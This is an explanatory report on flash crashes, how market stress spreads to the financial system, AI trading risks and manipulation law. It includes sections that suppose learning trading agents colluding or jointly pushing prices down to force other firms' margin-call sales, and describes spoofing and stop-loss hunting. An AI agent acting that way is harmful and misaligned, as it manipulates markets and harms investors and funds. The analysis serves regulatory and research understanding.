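American shares were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000. The main official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the American futures and securities regulators. It gives the following sequence, in Eastern time:

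| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast traders, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorb the sales |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
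| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Some shares and funds trade at absurd prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop |

The mutual fund company wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the press widely identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made one other sale at least as large in the 12 months before the crash. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

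Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with this rule sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, and it made up about half of all trading in the last seconds before the pause.

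### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and three co-authors, including Albert Kyle, who developed the price-impact model, obtained records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it. For *The Flash Crash*, they sorted over 15,000 accounts by how each had traded before the crash. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders.

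Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers together never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold around 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and some of them were probably buying futures and selling shares at the same time.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared the fast traders' holdings with the price second by second. On ordinary days, these traders tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, often by taking the last orders remaining at the best price. This pattern held during the crash, while the slower market makers' pattern changed.

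That finding complicates the common claim that fast traders fled. Their share of the day's volume dropped from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The two accounts are compatible, because a program that sells a moment before everyone else does little damage when there are plenty of buyers but makes things worse when there are almost none.

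The paper discusses a theory that explains why the buyers ran out. In a 2008 model by Huang and Wang, staying in the market all day is costly, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a large, temporary burst of selling. The price then has to fall far enough to attract other buyers, even if the asset's value hasn't changed.

### From futures to shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares in the same index or funds that track it. The futures recovered after the five-second pause, but many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally made markets in them had stopped quoting to check their systems and risks, so there was hardly anyone to take the other side of small investors' stop-loss orders.

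Some of these orders were matched with stub quotes, bids as low as a cent that market makers posted because exchange rules required them to quote a price. Accenture traded for a cent at 2:47:54. A little earlier, Procter & Gamble had fallen to $39.37, more than a third below its previous close. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, argued that such shares kept falling because the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them and orders went to less liquid venues. This is plausible for those two companies, but it does not fit CME's third example, 3M, which reached its low at 2:45:47, five seconds before the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in any of the three.

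Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about two billion shares, worth $56 billion. Over 98% of these changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges cancelled them. The cutoff was crude, since someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold it for $17 did not. Buyers also could not know the cutoff in advance. A firm that bought one share at a very low price and sold another to balance the risk could have the purchase cancelled and be left with only the sale. The regulators concluded that this uncertainty discouraged some firms from buying.

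### How much the sell program explains

According to the official account, the sell program triggered the crash, but several people have disputed this. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never sold aggressively, because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders. They also suggested that arbitrage between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash, which would have cut futures sellers off from buyers in the stock market.

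The program's pace is another reason for doubt. It sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. Even this faster selling was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned. The program could still have been the trigger at 2:45, when the remaining 1,050 buy orders would have lasted only 23 seconds at its earlier pace.

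The programs known to have been involved followed fixed rules that people had written. The official investigation reported no collusion between them, though neither it nor the study by Kirilenko and colleagues tested for tacit collusion. The fast traders' behavior in the last minutes looks more like competition than collusion, since each tried to sell its contracts before the others could, which lowered the price for all of them.

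### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from his parents' house in west London. He had commissioned software that placed large sell orders slightly above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders saw them but could almost never trade with them. According to the charges, Sarao ran this software for more than two hours on 6 May 2010. His false orders were worth up to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book. He switched the software off at about 2:40. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

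He may plausibly have contributed. Programs that forecast prices from the order book would have responded to the large excess of sell orders by lowering their bids or posting fewer of them. The CFTC claimed that his orders helped create this imbalance, which was one of the conditions for the crash.

The evidence that he caused the crash is weak. His orders, which he did not intend to fill, totaled about 3,600 contracts, while the mutual fund company sold 75,000. He had stopped before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the day from order-book messages in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash. They blamed the state of the market and the way the large sell order entered it. He may have made a thin market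 slightly thinner, but there is no way to measure by how much.

### Three later events

| | US government bonds, 15 October 2014 | Sterling, 7 October 2016 | European shares, 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unclear, though weak economic data had come out an hour earlier | Unclear, but heavy selling hit the market in a quiet hour | A trader's typing error |
| Size | Ten-year yield fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded | About 9% against the dollar | Up to 8% on the main Stockholm index |
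| Duration | 12 minutes | 38 seconds to the low, then several minutes of disorder | A few minutes |
| What stopped it | Fast traders switched from buying to selling | Forced selling probably ran out, and bids returned | The trader cancelled the order |

In the bond event, prices jumped instead of crashing, since a bond's yield falls when its price rises. The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies investigated it and found no single cause. According to the New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview*, the order book had thinned before the move began. Specialist trading firms then sharply increased their activity, first buying and later selling, while bank dealers at times withdrew their offers to sell. The agencies could not tell whether delays on the futures exchange or firms trading with themselves had contributed.

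The fall in sterling is better documented. It started just after midnight in London, when few people trade the currency. In the first eight seconds the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 on the main trading platform, but traders exchanged £252 million and spreads barely widened. Then the futures exchange paused trading, spreads jumped, and within 20 seconds no bids were left on several platforms. The pound touched $1.1491 before bids returned. The *Financial Times* article about Brexit that early commentary blamed appeared ten seconds after the fall began.

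BIS attributes much of the selling to dealers who had sold options. Their hedging, combined with client orders such as stop-losses, could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion as the price fell, while the two main platforms handled just over £2 billion in total in those ten minutes. Dealers had some freedom to delay, so not all of the £3.5 billion can have reached the market. The estimate still fits the timing well, because the estimated need to sell was greatest near $1.24, where trading became disorderly, and levelled off near the lowest prices.

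FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, from the British conduct regulator, reports that investment banks and other dealers amplified the fall by leaving the market. The firms that withdrew were not mainly high-frequency traders. BIS found that banks, specialist trading firms and firms serving small investors had all stopped quoting for between two and 30 minutes. People also played a part, since many programs, according to BIS, needed a manager's permission to restart, and some of the staff on duty in Asia had little experience of trading sterling and could take only small risks.

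The pause in futures trading may have made the 2016 sterling flash crash worse, because some market makers used futures prices to set their own quotes. In 2010 the pause came just before the recovery, but the E-mini traded on a single exchange. In 2016 traders could keep selling sterling elsewhere while futures trading was paused.

In the 2022 case the trigger is certain. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it and passed $189 billion to a program that would have sold it over the rest of the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, by the time the trader cancelled the order. It was a public holiday in Britain, so fewer people than usual were trading. The program followed its instructions, and better checks on the size of orders would have prevented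 the fall.

None of the three became a systemic crisis. In the sterling case, no systemically important institution suffered material losses, and other markets hardly moved. The official reports on 2014 and 2016 list many contributing factors, but investigators cannot tell from a single event which of them were necessary. Many quiet hours with thin order books pass without a crash. To find out what algorithmic trading usually does, researchers need data on many shares over many days.

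### Ordinary trading days

On ordinary days, algorithmic trading has mostly made it cheaper to trade. This effect is hard to measure because traders may choose to use programs for shares that are already liquid. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld addressed this problem in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) by studying the New York Stock Exchange's switch in 2003 from updating its published quotes by hand to updating them automatically, which helped trading programs. The exchange made the switch for different shares at different times, so the researchers could compare shares that already had the new system with shares that did not yet have it.

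They measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the amount traded. More algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads and more informative quotes for large companies, but the results for small companies were unclear. They noted that share prices were mostly rising in their sample, so they could not tell whether the benefit would survive in a turbulent or falling market.

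Races between high-speed traders raise investors' costs even when markets are calm. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured this effect on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), the source of the speed-race figures at the start of this report. Races to trade on an out-of-date quote happened about once a minute for a large British share and accounted for roughly a fifth of trading volume. Little money was at stake in each race, but market makers recover their losses through wider spreads. The researchers estimated that investors would pay 17% less for liquidity without these races.

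These results are compatible, because programs can be cheaper than the people they replaced and still waste money racing each other. The London study also helps explain why quotes disappear in a crash, because a price that changes every few milliseconds makes nearly every quote out of date. But the researchers did not measure crashes, so their results do not show that speed races cause them.

A more recent study looks at Taiwan, where the stock exchange switched in 2020 from matching orders in batches every few seconds to continuous trading. Aldridge reports that Lee and co-authors (2026) found clear improvements in liquidity and price efficiency for small and medium-sized companies afterward, but only marginal gains in efficiency for large ones. Faster traders got more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more than before. The study covers everyday market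 quality, so it supports the finding that continuous electronic trading can help liquidity, but it doesn't show what happens in a panic.

### Sudden moves in single shares

Many crashes are too small and too quick to make the news. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and co-authors counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within a second and a half. These events became much more common at durations too short for a person to react. They concluded that such markets had become a world of competing programs, and that the build-up of these events was connected with the financial crisis of 2008.

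The count is useful, but the data did not identify the traders, so the link to competing programs was an inference. A single large order can produce the same pattern. If a seller sends a market order for 5,000 shares when there are bids for only a few hundred at each price, the order uses up one price level after another, and the data show ten price falls in a row within a millisecond.

Golub, Keane and Poon had already found in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) that most such events came from a type of order that American rules allow to fill at successively worse prices on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. Braun and co-authors later examined individual trades in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018) and found that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of cases. Large market orders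 were also more common during the financial crisis, which would explain the rise in spikes in 2008 without any new behavior by programs. A feedback loop between programs may still account for some of the other cases, but the 18,520 spikes are weak evidence that programs regularly set off crashes among themselves.

Fast traders usually help to steady the price when a single share moves sharply. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard and co-authors examined the most extreme ten-second price moves on Nasdaq, using data that identified trades by high-frequency firms. On average, these firms traded against the move, for example by buying from investors who were selling in a hurry. The researchers found little evidence that the firms had caused the moves.

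### Stress across many shares

The same study found the opposite when several shares had extreme moves at once. High-frequency firms then took more liquidity than they supplied, which added to the pressure on prices. This does not show up in an average over all extreme moves, because most affect only one share.

Limited capital is a likely reason. Suppose a firm makes markets in 100 stocks and can afford to hold $10 million of unwanted shares. It can spend the whole $10 million on one stock that drops sharply, but only $100,000 on each if all 100 drop together. Its risk is also greater then, because gains on some stocks no longer offset losses on others. The 16 accounts in the E-mini had the same problem, since a futures contract on the whole index is a bet on 500 stocks at once.

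The evidence on automation is therefore strongest for ordinary days, where researchers have thousands of observations and a change in exchange rules that lets them separate cause from effect. Researchers also have many observations of shocks to single shares, but they cannot assign crashes at random, and fast traders may simply be good at picking the moves that will reverse. Market-wide stress is rare, and the clearest account of it covers one contract on one afternoon, with data on the same traders before and during the crash. Narrower spreads are evidence about ordinary days, so they do not prove that programs make markets safe during market-wide stress.

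Warning signals have the same weakness, because with so few crashes to test it on, a measure can easily look better than it is. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed a measure of one-sided trading called VPIN, and found that it was abnormally high in the hours before the 2010 crash. Andersen and Bondarenko replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that VPIN peaked only after the crash and was a poor predictor of volatility.

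### What carries over to agents that learn

The loop requires traders who sell when the price falls and market makers who can hold only limited positions, but it doesn't require any particular kind of program. Firms would presumably impose stop-losses and position limits on learning agents too, and these could force even an agent that correctly predicts a recovery to sell, or prevent it from buying more.

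Buying at the bottom of a flash crash makes money within minutes, so an agent trained on many such episodes might learn to buy, within its limits, and cushion the fall. But it would have to distinguish a flash crash from a lasting fall. Suppose the price has just dropped by 5%. If it recovers, a buyer gains about 5%, but if the bad news is real, the price falls by another 10%. Buying is worthwhile on average only if a recovery is more than twice as likely as a further fall. An agent trained mostly on crashes that reversed would overestimate the chance of recovery and buy too much in a genuine slump, until it reached its limit and had to sell.

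A learning market maker that lost money in one crash might also become too cautious and return to the market late. In the experiments with fund investors, Q-learning programs learned to avoid a good investment after a few bad losses and rarely tried it again. Colliard and colleagues' learning dealers raised their prices quickly when risk went up and lowered them slowly. If real market makers learned to do the same, liquidity would vanish quickly in a crash and take longer to come back.

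Traders can also exploit a fixed rule, as they did with Timber Hill's in Oslo. If a program sells 9% of recent volume, anyone who works out the rule can predict its next sales. If stop-loss orders cluster at a round number, traders can profit by pushing the price down to it. A learning agent could find such patterns by trial and error, but there is no public record of one doing so in a real crash.

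The statistical studies apply less well to learning agents than the mechanism does. Apart from the Taiwanese study, their data come from 2003 to 2015, and they measure fast or automated trading as a whole. The fast traders of 2010 behaved during the crash as they had on the three days before it, so someone who knew their ordinary trading could have predicted how they would react. A learning agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something it has never done with real money, and no one could predict this from records of its trading on calm days. To study the question, researchers would need account-level data like Kirilenko and colleagues', with each account labeled by whether its program learns.

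## How a market crash spreads to the financial system

Most flash crashes cause lasting harm to few firms because prices recover before firms have to cover their losses. Futures traders usually settle their gains and losses with a clearing house once or twice a day, and an American mutual fund prices its shares once, at the close. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier level after 36 minutes. People who sold near the bottom lost money, but the buyers gained the same amount, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

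A crash is more dangerous if prices are still down when lenders and clearing houses demand payment, especially if the firms that owe the money have borrowed heavily. It is also more dangerous if it ruins an institution that other firms need for trading, payment or credit.

### The borrowing spiral

Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100 and has borrowed 90 to buy them. The other 10 is its equity, the part that belongs to its investors. If prices fall by 3%, the assets are worth 97 and the equity is only 7, because the fund still owes 90. If its lenders allow it to hold ten times its equity, it can now hold only 70, so it must sell 27. In general,

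forced sale = (leverage − 1) × loss

where leverage is assets divided by equity. At a leverage of 10, each dollar lost forces the fund to sell $9 of assets. At a leverage of 2, it sells $1, and a fund that hasn't borrowed doesn't have to sell anything.

Suppose the sale lowers the price by another 2% before an identical second fund has sold. That fund's assets are now worth about 95 and its equity about 5, so it must sell about 44. The first fund to sell gets a better price, so every fund has a reason to sell early, even if all of them think the asset is already underpriced.

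A forced sale also makes part of a temporary loss permanent. If the price returns to where it started, the first fund's remaining holdings of 70 gain about 2.2, which brings its equity to 9.2. It doesn't recover the other 0.8, because the 27 it sold belonged to someone else when the price rose.

This spiral happened in September 2022 in British government bonds, known as gilts, which are among the world's safest assets. A British budget with large unfunded tax cuts made gilt prices fall. Many pension schemes held gilts through funds that had borrowed against them. Lenders demanded more collateral, the funds sold gilts to raise it, and prices fell further. The Bank of England began buying gilts five days after the budget and bought £19.3 billion worth over the next two and a half weeks. The funds did not need to collude to sell at the same time, because they held similar positions and faced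 similar demands for collateral.

### Margin, clearing and settlement

Margin is the collateral a trader must post to keep a position open. When the position loses money, the broker or clearing house issues a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral. If the trader can't pay, the broker closes the position.

A trader can also face a margin call without having lost anything. If a clearing house requires margin of 5%, a fund with 10 in cash can hold a position of 200. If volatility rises and the clearing house raises the requirement to 10%, the fund must add another 10 in cash or sell half its position. The higher requirement protects the clearing house, but it forces sales when buyers are scarce.

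Clearing houses prevent one trader's default from directly causing losses for everyone who traded with it. Suppose a member defaults, and closing its positions costs 150. The clearing house might cover this with 100 of the member's margin, 20 from the member's contribution to a shared default fund, and 10 of its own capital. The other members' contributions to the fund would cover the last 20. In September 2018, a Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm after a bet on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices went wrong, and the other members lost about €107 million. They had to refill the fund, but the clearing house kept operating. A systemic crisis would require much larger losses, probably from several defaults at once, and members too weak to pay their share.

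Investment funds can spread a market fall when investors withdraw their money. If a fund with assets of $100 million has $5 million in cash and investors withdraw $12 million, it must sell $7 million of assets. Investors who leave early may get a price that doesn't yet reflect the cost of those sales, so the investors who stay pay that cost. Investors have little reason to leave if prices recover before the market closes.

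According to CNA, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that AI agents acting for retail customers could accelerate bank runs even if the agents were legitimate. Bank runs can already happen quickly without them. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. An agent that moves savings whenever it finds a safer account could also make a run larger by withdrawing money for customers who would not have heard the news in time.

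Settlement, the exchange of the asset for the money, adds another delay. American share trades settle after one business day, and a buyer might fail before then. Clearing houses ask for margin to cover that risk. Immediate settlement would remove the risk, but traders would need the full amount in advance, so market makers would have less money to buy with in a crash.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

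A firm can also ruin itself without a market crash. Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The main account of its failure is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it.

Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which started the old function there too.

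In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about 7% of those two positions combined. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

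The damage stayed mostly within Knight. Goldman Sachs bought the unwanted positions, customers sent their orders to competitors, and investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. US share trades then took three business days to settle, so the trades of 1 August were due on 6 August, the day Knight announced the rescue. If no one had rescued Knight and it had been unable to pay, its clearing house would have had to complete or unwind the trades.

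Knight's program followed fixed rules and had no competitor to collude with. A learning agent with the same access to the market could do similar damage. Limits on order size and total position would have stopped either one.

### The crypto liquidations of 10–11 October 2025

The largest recent example of a margin spiral took place on crypto exchanges. After President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that bitcoin fell more than 14%, from about $122,600 to $104,800. Anyone who had bought near the top with more than about seven times leverage would have lost their whole margin.

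*Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, by insights4vc, counts 1.62 million liquidated accounts and estimates that 87% of the liquidated positions were bets on rising prices. CoinGecko reports $6.93 billion of liquidations in 40 minutes, including $3.21 billion in a single minute. It says the 40-minute total was about 70% of all liquidations, but by its own figures the share is closer to 36%.

The $19 billion is the total size of the positions that were forcibly closed, so the losses were much smaller. An analyst quoted in PulseWire's *$19B Crypto Liquidations Didn’t Mean $19B in Losses* assumes average leverage of about ten and puts the capital lost at between $1 billion and several billion. According to CoinDesk's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* (2025), the total value of open perpetual futures (futures with no expiry date) fell by 43% to $123 billion. Forced closures account for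 only part of this drop of about $93 billion, which also includes falling prices and positions that traders closed themselves.

When a losing trader's margin ran out and nobody would take over the position at a good enough price, some exchanges used automatic deleveraging, which closes winning positions on the other side. This keeps the exchange solvent but can hurt a careful trader. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of ether and has used futures to bet the same amount on a price fall, so its gains and losses cancel. If the exchange closes the futures after a 6% fall and ether then falls another 6% from its starting price, the firm loses $60,000 it thought it had hedged. The firm may sell its ether to avoid such a loss, which pushes the price down further.

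The crash was much worse on some exchanges than on others. Cosmos's token, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, according to CoinShares. *Derivatives-Driven Unwind* reports a fall of only 20–30% on Coinbase. Normally arbitrageurs would have bought on Binance and sold on Coinbase, but insights4vc reports that technical failures kept many traders from doing so or from adding collateral. Traders could therefore lose their positions even if they had enough money to add collateral.

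USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.65 on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on other large venues. A trader's margin of 100,000 USDe on Binance was then worth only $65,000 there. CoinDesk reports that the fall in price triggered further liquidations. Eisenberg exploited the same weakness at Mango Markets, where a price from a thin market set the value of collateral.

Binance had the wildest prices but reported fewer liquidations than Hyperliquid. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* puts Hyperliquid's total at more than $10 billion and Binance's at about $2.4 billion. These figures probably understate Binance's share, because its public data feed showed at most one liquidation a second for each contract, while Hyperliquid recorded all of them on a blockchain.

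The cause of the crash is still disputed. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* lists a deliberate attack, excessive leverage and a systemic failure among the possible causes. No public evidence shows that learning agents colluded to start it. The programs that closed the positions followed fixed rules, which are enough to explain why the selling continued.

The losses stayed almost entirely within crypto. American shares had also fallen on the tariff threat, but most of the liquidations came after the stock market had closed, and shares recovered part of their losses the following Monday. No major bank or clearing house failed. Traders had posted their margin in advance, and insurance funds and automatic deleveraging absorbed much of what the margin didn't cover. Binance used about $188 million to cover bad debts, according to insights4vc. Banks had lent little against these positions, so the spiral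 didn't reach them.

### Would AI make a crisis faster and more severe?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI amplifies the effects of heavy borrowing, liquidity stress and opacity. In normal times, financial firms try to maximize profit. When they fear for their survival, they sell risky assets, hoard cash and stop lending to firms whose condition they can't judge. AI would let them make this switch within minutes instead of days.

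In the model, each trader chooses whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run reaches θ, which measures the system's strength. A trader who runs earns nothing. Staying always costs c but pays b only if there is no crisis, so a trader who stays earns b − c without a crisis and loses c in one. Each trader sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

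AI traders always succeed when they try to run, while people succeed only with probability p. If µ is the share of traders that are AI, a crisis happens whenever θ is below

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 if all traders are human, 0.40 if half are AI, and 0.50 if all are AI. A system with a strength of 0.35 would therefore survive a scare if all traders were human, but not if half were AI.

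The size of this effect depends on how hard it is for people to sell. If p is 0.95, replacing every person with AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50. In stock and futures markets, where programs already do most of the trading, p is probably high. The effect could be larger in markets where sellers still have to phone around for a buyer, such as those for many corporate bonds.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe two other effects. Better information makes AI traders' private estimates of θ more accurate, so almost all of them run when θ is below the threshold and almost all stay when it is above. The threshold itself does not change. Shared information may also let traders coordinate on a run, even when the system would survive if they all stayed. More accurate private estimates make this coordination less likely, because it requires shared information that is accurate enough compared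 with those estimates. The paper does not measure which effect would be stronger.

The formula does not support all of the paper's conclusions. It does not include time, so it cannot show that a crisis would be faster. It treats a crisis as something that either happens or doesn't, so it cannot show that one would be more severe. A trader who runs earns the same whether they leave first or last, so the model omits the race for a better price that Danielsson and Uthemann describe and that the borrowing spiral produces. Nobody in the model can buy, although buyers with spare capital usually end a flash crash.

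The model also has no variables for borrowing, liquidity stress or opacity. One could add borrowing by treating c as the cost of financing a position. If lenders raised that cost so that c/b went from 0.5 to 0.6, the threshold in the half-AI market would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. In this example, the higher financing cost would do almost as much damage as replacing half the people with AI.

The "wrong-way risk" argument is that firms come to trust AI because it does well in ordinary conditions, then give it decisions that matter most in conditions it has never seen. If a margin model trained on calm years sets margins too low, traders borrow more and prices become more fragile. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives a related example, in which a program trained during decades of falling interest rates may learn simply to hold long-term bonds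 and keep doing so when rates rise. Several firms' programs could learn this from the same history, and the firms could then face margin calls at the same time.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks stop fast runs with emergency lending that starts automatically. The Bank of England had days to design its response to the 2022 gilt crisis, but a spiral among faster traders might leave less time. If AI traders know that help will arrive once prices fall by a certain amount, they have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. However, funds may borrow more if they expect a rescue.

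### The Bank of England's November 2026 assessment

According to the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. This borrowing could turn a fall in prices into a crisis. The Bank's market contacts suggested that French bond yields had risen partly because hedge funds cut their positions. The effect on other markets was limited, and gilts continued to trade normally. But the Bank warns that in a severe shock, such selling could spread stress to the banks that finance the funds.

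Hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts in November 2025, the most since the Bank of England began tracking the figure in 2017, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. The Bank's *Opening remarks* (2026) from July report that their net borrowing then fell by around 40% by mid-April, mostly in the five weeks after war broke out in the Middle East, and began rising again from the end of May. The gilt market coped with this retreat over weeks, but that does not show that it could cope with the same retreat in an afternoon. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also noted that hedge funds' leverage in shares had risen significantly, which exposes their prime brokers, the banks that lend to them and handle their trades.

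None of this borrowing depends on AI trading. The November report mentions the difficulty of controlling "multi-agent dynamics" in a passage about cyber and operational risk, so it is not evidence that trading agents have destabilized a market. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's committee sees a risk that financial agents more broadly could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if every agent works as intended. The committee considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited so far. In the October survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

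Dependence on common providers could disrupt trading even if the agents make different decisions. Suppose ten market makers of equal size quote prices in a market, and four of them run on the same cloud service or language model. If that service fails, 40% of the quotes disappear and each sale moves the price about 67% further. An outage can also stop a solvent firm from meeting a margin call, as frozen exchanges did to crypto traders in 2025. The Bank of England has pointed to recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reports that the British Treasury has asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to monitor how far the system relies on the same outside suppliers.

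The Bank worries more about other AI risks than about AI trading. One is that AI companies may earn less than investors expect. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the big data-center companies have financial exposures of more than $4 trillion, partly through complex debt. If their shares and bonds fell, lenders could lose money even if people made every trade. Another risk is a cyber attack, which Breeden called her most immediate concern for financial stability. An attack could stop payments without moving share prices. Neither risk comes from AI trading, but either shock could start the borrowing spiral, and trading agents might then make it worse.

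### Which routes need collusion

| Route from a shock to other firms | Does it need collusion? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Indebted funds sell into a falling market | No | Yes, in gilts in 2022 |
| A default costs a clearing house's other members money | No | Yes, in Nordic power in 2018 |
| Faulty software ruins a firm that others depend on | No | Nearly, at Knight in 2012 |
| A shared provider fails and several firms stop trading | No | Outages have, but no known systemic crisis |
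| Customers' AI agents move their deposits together | No | No known case |
| Several traders push a price down to trigger others' margin calls | Only if none can do it alone | No known case with AI agents |

Collusion could still make the other routes worse by reducing liquidity, as it did in the simulations, so that each forced sale lowers the price further.

For the last route, suppose the fund in the borrowing example has to sell once the price has fallen by 3%, and three agents that have bet on a fall can each push the price down by 1%. One agent acting alone would pay for the price impact without triggering the sale. If all three acted together, they would force the fund to sell assets worth 27 and could profit from the further fall, but they would have to agree to do this or learn to act at the same moment. An agent large enough to move the price by 3% could trigger the sale alone,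 and so could any of the three if bad news had already lowered the price by 2%.

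## What the law forbids and what surveillance can see

Most of the relevant laws depend on what people agreed or intended. If the owners of the three agents in the last example agreed to push the price down and force the fund to sell, they would risk charges of both conspiracy and manipulation. But if the agents learned to sell at the same moment without any contact between their owners, prosecutors would find no conspiracy, and in the United States they might not be able to prove manipulation either.

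### Agreement, intent and effect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Prosecutors and plaintiffs must therefore prove an agreement, though circumstantial evidence can be enough.

American manipulation law depends on the trader's state of mind. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures, has defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In share markets, the Securities Exchange Act forbids moving a price through a series of trades in order to induce others to buy or sell. Broader anti-fraud rules in both markets generally also cover recklessness, which roughly means ignoring an obvious risk of misleading people.

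The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation by its effect, so a regulator does not have to prove intent. Article 12 covers any trade, order or other behavior that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that secures an abnormal or artificial price. Traders can defend themselves by proving that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators accept. Intent also matters for criminal charges, because EU law only requires countries to make manipulation a crime when it is serious and intentional.

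### Two learners that collude

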